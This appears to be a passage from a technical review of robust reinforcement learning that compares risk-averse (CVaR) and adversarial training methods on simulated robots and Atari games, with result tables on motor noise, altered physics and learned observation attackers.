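Both methods should get the same amount of simulated experience and the same computing time, because methods can differ widely in how much of each they use. A method with a learned adversary may spend half its simulated steps training the adversary, while a method that learns a model of the environment needs fewer steps but more computation. The tester should also put equal effort into choosing each method's settings, since α and the adversary's strength both strongly affect the result.

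The test perturbations should play no part in training or in choosing settings. A minimax method trained on robots with masses between 3 and 9 has an advantage on that range over a CVaR method trained only on a mass of 6. If the test uses an adaptive attacker, the tester has to train a new one against each finished policy, because an attack that works well on one policy may fail on another.

A single average can hide the rare failures that a robustness test is meant to measure. Suppose policy A returns 90 in the original simulator, 80 in 19 of 20 altered ones and 0 in the last, while policy B returns 70 everywhere. Across the altered simulators, A has a higher average than B, at 76, but it averages only 40 in the worst tenth of them and returns 0 in the worst one. Researchers should therefore report the return in the original simulator separately from the average, tail and worst returns in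 the altered ones, and state whether the tail consists of bad episodes or bad simulators.

Scores from different papers can't replace such a test. TRPO scored 5,093 on HalfCheetah in Pinto and colleagues' experiments and 2,015 in Foffano and colleagues'. That gap is larger than most of the differences between methods within either paper.

### Random disturbances

In *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020) tested how CVaR policies handle motor noise. Their critic represents the return distribution by 51 samples, and the actor learns to raise the average of the lowest ones. They trained five policies for each risk level on three simulated robots without noise. They then added normally distributed noise of several strengths to the motor commands and ran 1,000 episodes with each policy.

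On BipedalWalker, every cautious policy did better than the risk-neutral one at every noise level. On Walker2d, the policy with α = 0.5 was the most robust, and the risk-neutral policy was the most sensitive to noise. On HalfCheetah, the best level was 0.9 (0.1 in the paper's convention), which is only slightly cautious.

The equivalence between CVaR and robustness doesn't explain the last two results well. The simulators for Walker2d and HalfCheetah are deterministic, so a policy's CVaR should be close to its mean at every α. The spread in the critic's samples may instead come from its prediction errors. The actor would then avoid actions whose value the critic predicts poorly, which could also help when the motors are noisy.

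In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) trained policies against an adversary that interferes with the robot's actions. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the robot's with probability p. In the other, the robot carries out the mixture (1 − p)a + pā, where a is its own action and ā is the adversary's. The main tests used p = 0.1. They then tested the policies while random actions replaced some of the robot's own. In most tasks, both versions did better than DDPG, an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, with or without these disturbances.

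Both papers found an improvement over risk-neutral training, but they used different learning algorithms and different kinds of noise, so the evidence doesn't favour either approach. Neither comparison included a risk-neutral policy trained with the noise used in the test. That baseline matters because training with random pushes sometimes did better than RARL in Lee and Lee's pendulum experiment.

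### Wrong masses, friction and gravity

Tessler and colleagues also tested their policies on robots with masses not used in training. They chose the settings on the hopper, with five training runs per setting and 100 test episodes per run. The version that replaces actions did best with p between 0.1 and 0.15. The version that mixes actions was often competitive, but small changes in its settings could change the result radically. With the settings chosen on the hopper, both versions did better than DDPG on most other robots.

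InvertedPendulum, where the robot balances a pole on a cart, was an exception. The policy trained against replaced actions did worse there than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary was too strong for the robot to learn the task, or that settings chosen on the hopper didn't suit the pendulum.

In M2TD3, from *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022), the adversary chooses the physical parameters. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a set of parameters, such as a mass and a friction coefficient, and stores them with every step. The critic learns to predict returns for different parameters. Every few steps, the algorithm changes the actor to raise the predicted return under the parameters that currently seem worst, and changes those parameters to lower it. The parameters stay fixed during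 an episode, as a real robot's mass would, whereas a RARL adversary can apply different forces at every step.

Foffano and colleagues compared M2TD3 with two CVaR methods, CPPO and their own AD-RRL. CPPO adds a CVaR constraint to PPO. AD-RRL trains the policy on bad trajectories from a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until a plausible trajectory remains. AD-RRL shifts each step towards trajectories with a lower predicted return. Because the learned model is random, AD-RRL can find bad outcomes even if the simulator is deterministic.

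AD-RRL sets the size of the shifts from α to try to keep any trajectory from becoming more than 1/α times as likely. But shifting a normal distribution can make some outcomes more likely by any factor. With a single denoising step and α = 0.1, an outcome at the shifted average becomes 10 times as likely, and one twice as far from the original average becomes 1,000 times as likely. The rule instead limits the KL divergence to log(1/α), which is the limit for EVaR. AD-RRL's adversary can therefore be stronger than CVaR's at the same α.

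Training ran for 1.5 million steps with standard physics, and quantities such as body mass, friction, gravity and motor strength were then varied. AD-RRL did better than M2TD3 on all five robots. The next table gives mean returns before any change in the physics. PolyGRAD is the diffusion method that AD-RRL extends by adding a shift towards bad trajectories.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Reacher | InvertedPendulum |
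|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 | −4.0 | 1,000 |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 | −4.5 | 1,000 |
| CPPO | 2,596 | 2,173 | 2,164 | −6.1 | 980 |
| PPO | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 | −5.2 | 1,000 |
| M2TD3 | 362 | 3,117 | 2,948 | −21.3 | 635 |

M2TD3 had hardly learned to hop, and it couldn't balance the pole reliably even with the standard physics. Its low returns on these robots under changed physics are therefore weak evidence of how minimax training performs when it works. It is also unclear how M2TD3 was trained, because the paper reports that all agents trained with fixed physics, but M2TD3 needs varied physics to learn which parameters are worst.

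The results for CPPO and M2TD3 are also mixed. CPPO had the higher unperturbed return on the hopper, Reacher and the pendulum, while M2TD3 was ahead on HalfCheetah and the walker, though its lead on the walker was only about one standard error.

The comparison between AD-RRL and PolyGRAD is more informative because the two methods share most of their design. On the hopper, PolyGRAD earned slightly higher returns than AD-RRL under standard physics, but its returns fell more when the physics changed. This supports training on bad trajectories from a learned model, but it isn't evidence that CVaR is better than minimax training in general, since AD-RRL also generates its data adversarially. AD-RRL's returns also fell under extreme changes in some tasks. Foffano and colleagues suggest this happened because its training trajectories remained plausible under the original physics and so rarely resembled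 the extreme cases.

When the physical parameters are wrong, the direct evidence favours AD-RRL over M2TD3 as implemented in this experiment, but it only weakly favours CVaR as an objective.

### Attackers that respond to the policy

An adaptive attacker learns to exploit a particular policy's weaknesses. Tessler and colleagues trained against an attacker on actions but didn't use one in the tests that varied mass. Wu and colleagues trained new attackers against finished policies, but compared RACER only with methods that weren't trained on CVaR.

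Most of the evidence on adaptive attackers concerns false observations. At every step, the attacker may change each number that the robot observes by up to ε, while the actual environment stays the same. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, train a policy for this threat without training an attacker. Their method, WocaR-RL, calculates bounds on the actions that a false observation could cause. A second critic then learns the return if the attacker always causes the worst of these actions, using the target

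r + γ · min over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where a′ ranges over the actions within the bounds. The policy learns to raise this worst-case value along with its ordinary return. A further penalty discourages different actions for similar observations, especially in states where a wrong action would be costly.

The table shows results on four Atari games in which the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3/255. The scores under attack were measured against PA-AD, a learned attacker and the strongest of the three tested. SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN also make the network less sensitive to false observations, but they don't estimate how repeated attacks affect the total return.

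| Method | Pong | BankHeist | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 1,308 | 34.0 | 45,527 |
| WocaR-DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 1,220 | 31.2 | 44,156 |
| DQN, attacked | −19.0 | 102 | 4.7 | 203 |
| SA-DQN, attacked | 18.7 | 489 | 9.5 | 5,516 |
| RADIAL-DQN, attacked | 13.2 | 508 | 10.8 | 1,290 |
| WocaR-DQN, attacked | 19.7 | 754 | 12.3 | 8,239 |

WocaR-DQN had the highest score under attack in every game, but in RoadRunner it still lost more than 80% of its return.

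A later comparison on simulated robots reached a very different result for the same method. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested six methods against 2,328 learned attackers per policy, compared with between 30 and about 200 in earlier papers. Two of the methods, SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA, alternate between training the policy and training an attacker. SA-Reg and Radial correspond to the two other defences in the Atari table.

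The paper's own method, Advis, reuses the trajectories from ordinary training. It calculates how far a false observation could move the policy's action probabilities, then assumes that good actions become as unlikely as possible and bad ones as likely as possible. It multiplies the resulting probability ratios over successive steps and uses the products to weight the returns. These estimates are approximate, although the paper describes some of them as unbiased, because the worst false observation can differ from one action to another and the assumed probabilities therefore needn't add up to 1.

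Each cell in the next table gives the mean return without an attack, then the return against the strongest attacker. (The paper averages the middle half of the returns.)

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
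| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

WocaR-RL had the lowest return under attack on all three robots, although Liang and colleagues had found it better than SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA on the same types of robot. Andam and colleagues used a larger set of attackers, which may have exposed weaknesses that the earlier tests did not reveal. They also used new implementations, a newer simulator and the same small network for every method, so it isn't clear which change caused the reversal.

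A defence tested against only a few attackers can appear strong because those attackers happen to work better against other policies. In tests of 432 versions of one attack against six policies, the 5% that were most successful overlapped little from policy to policy.

Andam and colleagues also report CVaR, but over attackers instead of episodes, so at α = 0.01 it is the average return against the strongest 1% of attackers. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, Advis had the highest CVaR at every level from 0.01 to 0.1. On Walker2d, it did better than SA-Reg up to about α = 0.02 and worse above that. In this test, α is unrelated to the probability of an attack. Adding many weak attackers to the set would raise the CVaR at 0.01 without making the policy any safer.

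A further test used another learning algorithm, A3C, and one type of attacker:

| Robot | Method | Lowest return | CVaR at 0.01 | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | SA-Reg | 3,638 | 3,678 | 3,877 |
| HalfCheetah | Radial | 4,045 | 4,058 | 4,146 |
| HalfCheetah | Advis | 4,164 | 4,175 | 4,186 |
| Hopper | SA-Reg | 992 | 995 | 999 |
| Hopper | Radial | 955 | 980 | 1,016 |
| Hopper | Advis | 996 | 1,008 | 1,022 |
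| Walker2d | SA-Reg | 714 | 750 | 993 |
| Walker2d | Radial | 1,726 | 1,745 | 1,766 |
| Walker2d | Advis | 2,170 | 2,263 | 2,437 |

Advis has the highest score on every robot and every measure, but on the hopper its lead over the next method is at most 14 points, with standard deviations of around 100.

In the main comparison, Andam and colleagues selected each method's final settings by its results against the full set of attackers, then reported its results against the same set. The scores are therefore probably somewhat too high, and a method with more settings to choose from can benefit more.

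None of these attacks on observations were tested on a policy trained with CVaR. Liang and colleagues argue that risk-sensitive training addresses a different problem, because the environment's own randomness doesn't depend on the policy, while an attacker can adapt to it. However, CVaR's adversary also adapts to the policy. The greater difficulty is its limited budget. Suppose a policy chooses its actions from a normal distribution, and false observations shift the mean by half a standard deviation at each of 1,000 steps. Each step adds half the squared shift, measured in standard deviations, to the KL divergence, for a total of 125. CVaR's adversary could do the same only if α were below 10⁻⁵⁴. Even with shifts of a tenth of a standard deviation, α couldn't be above 0.007.

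A CVaR policy might still resist such attacks better than this guarantee implies. Li and colleagues' certified bounds improved with moderate risk aversion, although they used exponential utility rather than CVaR, and their derivation covers only one false observation. Against an adaptive attacker, the evidence clearly favours methods designed for the attack over ordinary training, but we can't tell from it how much better they are than CVaR training.

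### Cost, access and stability

The methods differ in what the designer has to control during training:

| Method | What the designer must control | What the method learns besides the policy and its usual critic |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues' CVaR method | nothing extra | the return distribution |
| AD-RRL | nothing extra | a model of whole trajectories |
| Action-robust training | the robot's actions | an adversary |
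| M2TD3 | the simulator's physical parameters | the worst parameters |
| SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA | the robot's observations | an adversary |
| WocaR-RL | nothing extra | a worst-case critic |
| Advis | nothing extra | nothing |

CVaR methods don't always need less access to the training environment. EPOpt varies the simulator's parameters and CeSoR chooses the training conditions, while *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* collects data from a single environment. ACReL needs the most detailed access because its adversary changes the probabilities of the next states.

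A learned adversary also adds computing time. On HalfCheetah, Andam and colleagues found that PA-ATLA took 3.9 times as long as ordinary PPO, SA-ATLA and WocaR-RL about 2.1 times, and SA-Reg 1.9 times. Advis took 1.4 times as long when its batches were close in size to those of the other methods. Liang and colleagues report that WocaR-RL needed about half the training time of the best earlier method on three of four robots. These timings include no CVaR method. AD-RRL trains a diffusion model as well as a policy, and Foffano and colleagues list reducing computation as a goal for future work. When they gave the methods without a learned model twice as many simulated steps, AD-RRL remained better or about equal on average.

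The evidence on stability doesn't favour either approach. On the walker, the standard error of the mean return was 187 for AD-RRL, 511 for CPPO and 599 for M2TD3. On HalfCheetah, it was 247, 423 and 55. The number of training runs ranges from three per method in Andam and colleagues' tests to 20 in Liang and colleagues' robot experiments.

### Return without perturbations

Robust training doesn't always lower the unperturbed return. AD-RRL scored higher than PolyGRAD on three robots with standard physics. Its largest lead in points, on the walker, was only 1.8 standard errors. Singh and colleagues found that a cautious policy was also the best on Walker2d without noise.

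Tessler and colleagues found a similar benefit from adversarial training. To test where it came from, they collected the training data without the adversary's interference. The version that mixes actions kept most of its improvement, so the robust objective itself seems to have helped, but the version that replaces actions lost its improvement. On the hopper, that version also did better than DDPG without added exploration noise, which suggests that the adversary's actions helped the robot explore.

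Defences against false observations more clearly reduced performance when observations were accurate. Without perturbations, WocaR-DQN scored 3% below ordinary DQN in RoadRunner, 7% below in BankHeist and 8% below in Freeway. On the hopper, Advis had the highest return under attack but scored 27% less than SA-Reg when there was no attack.
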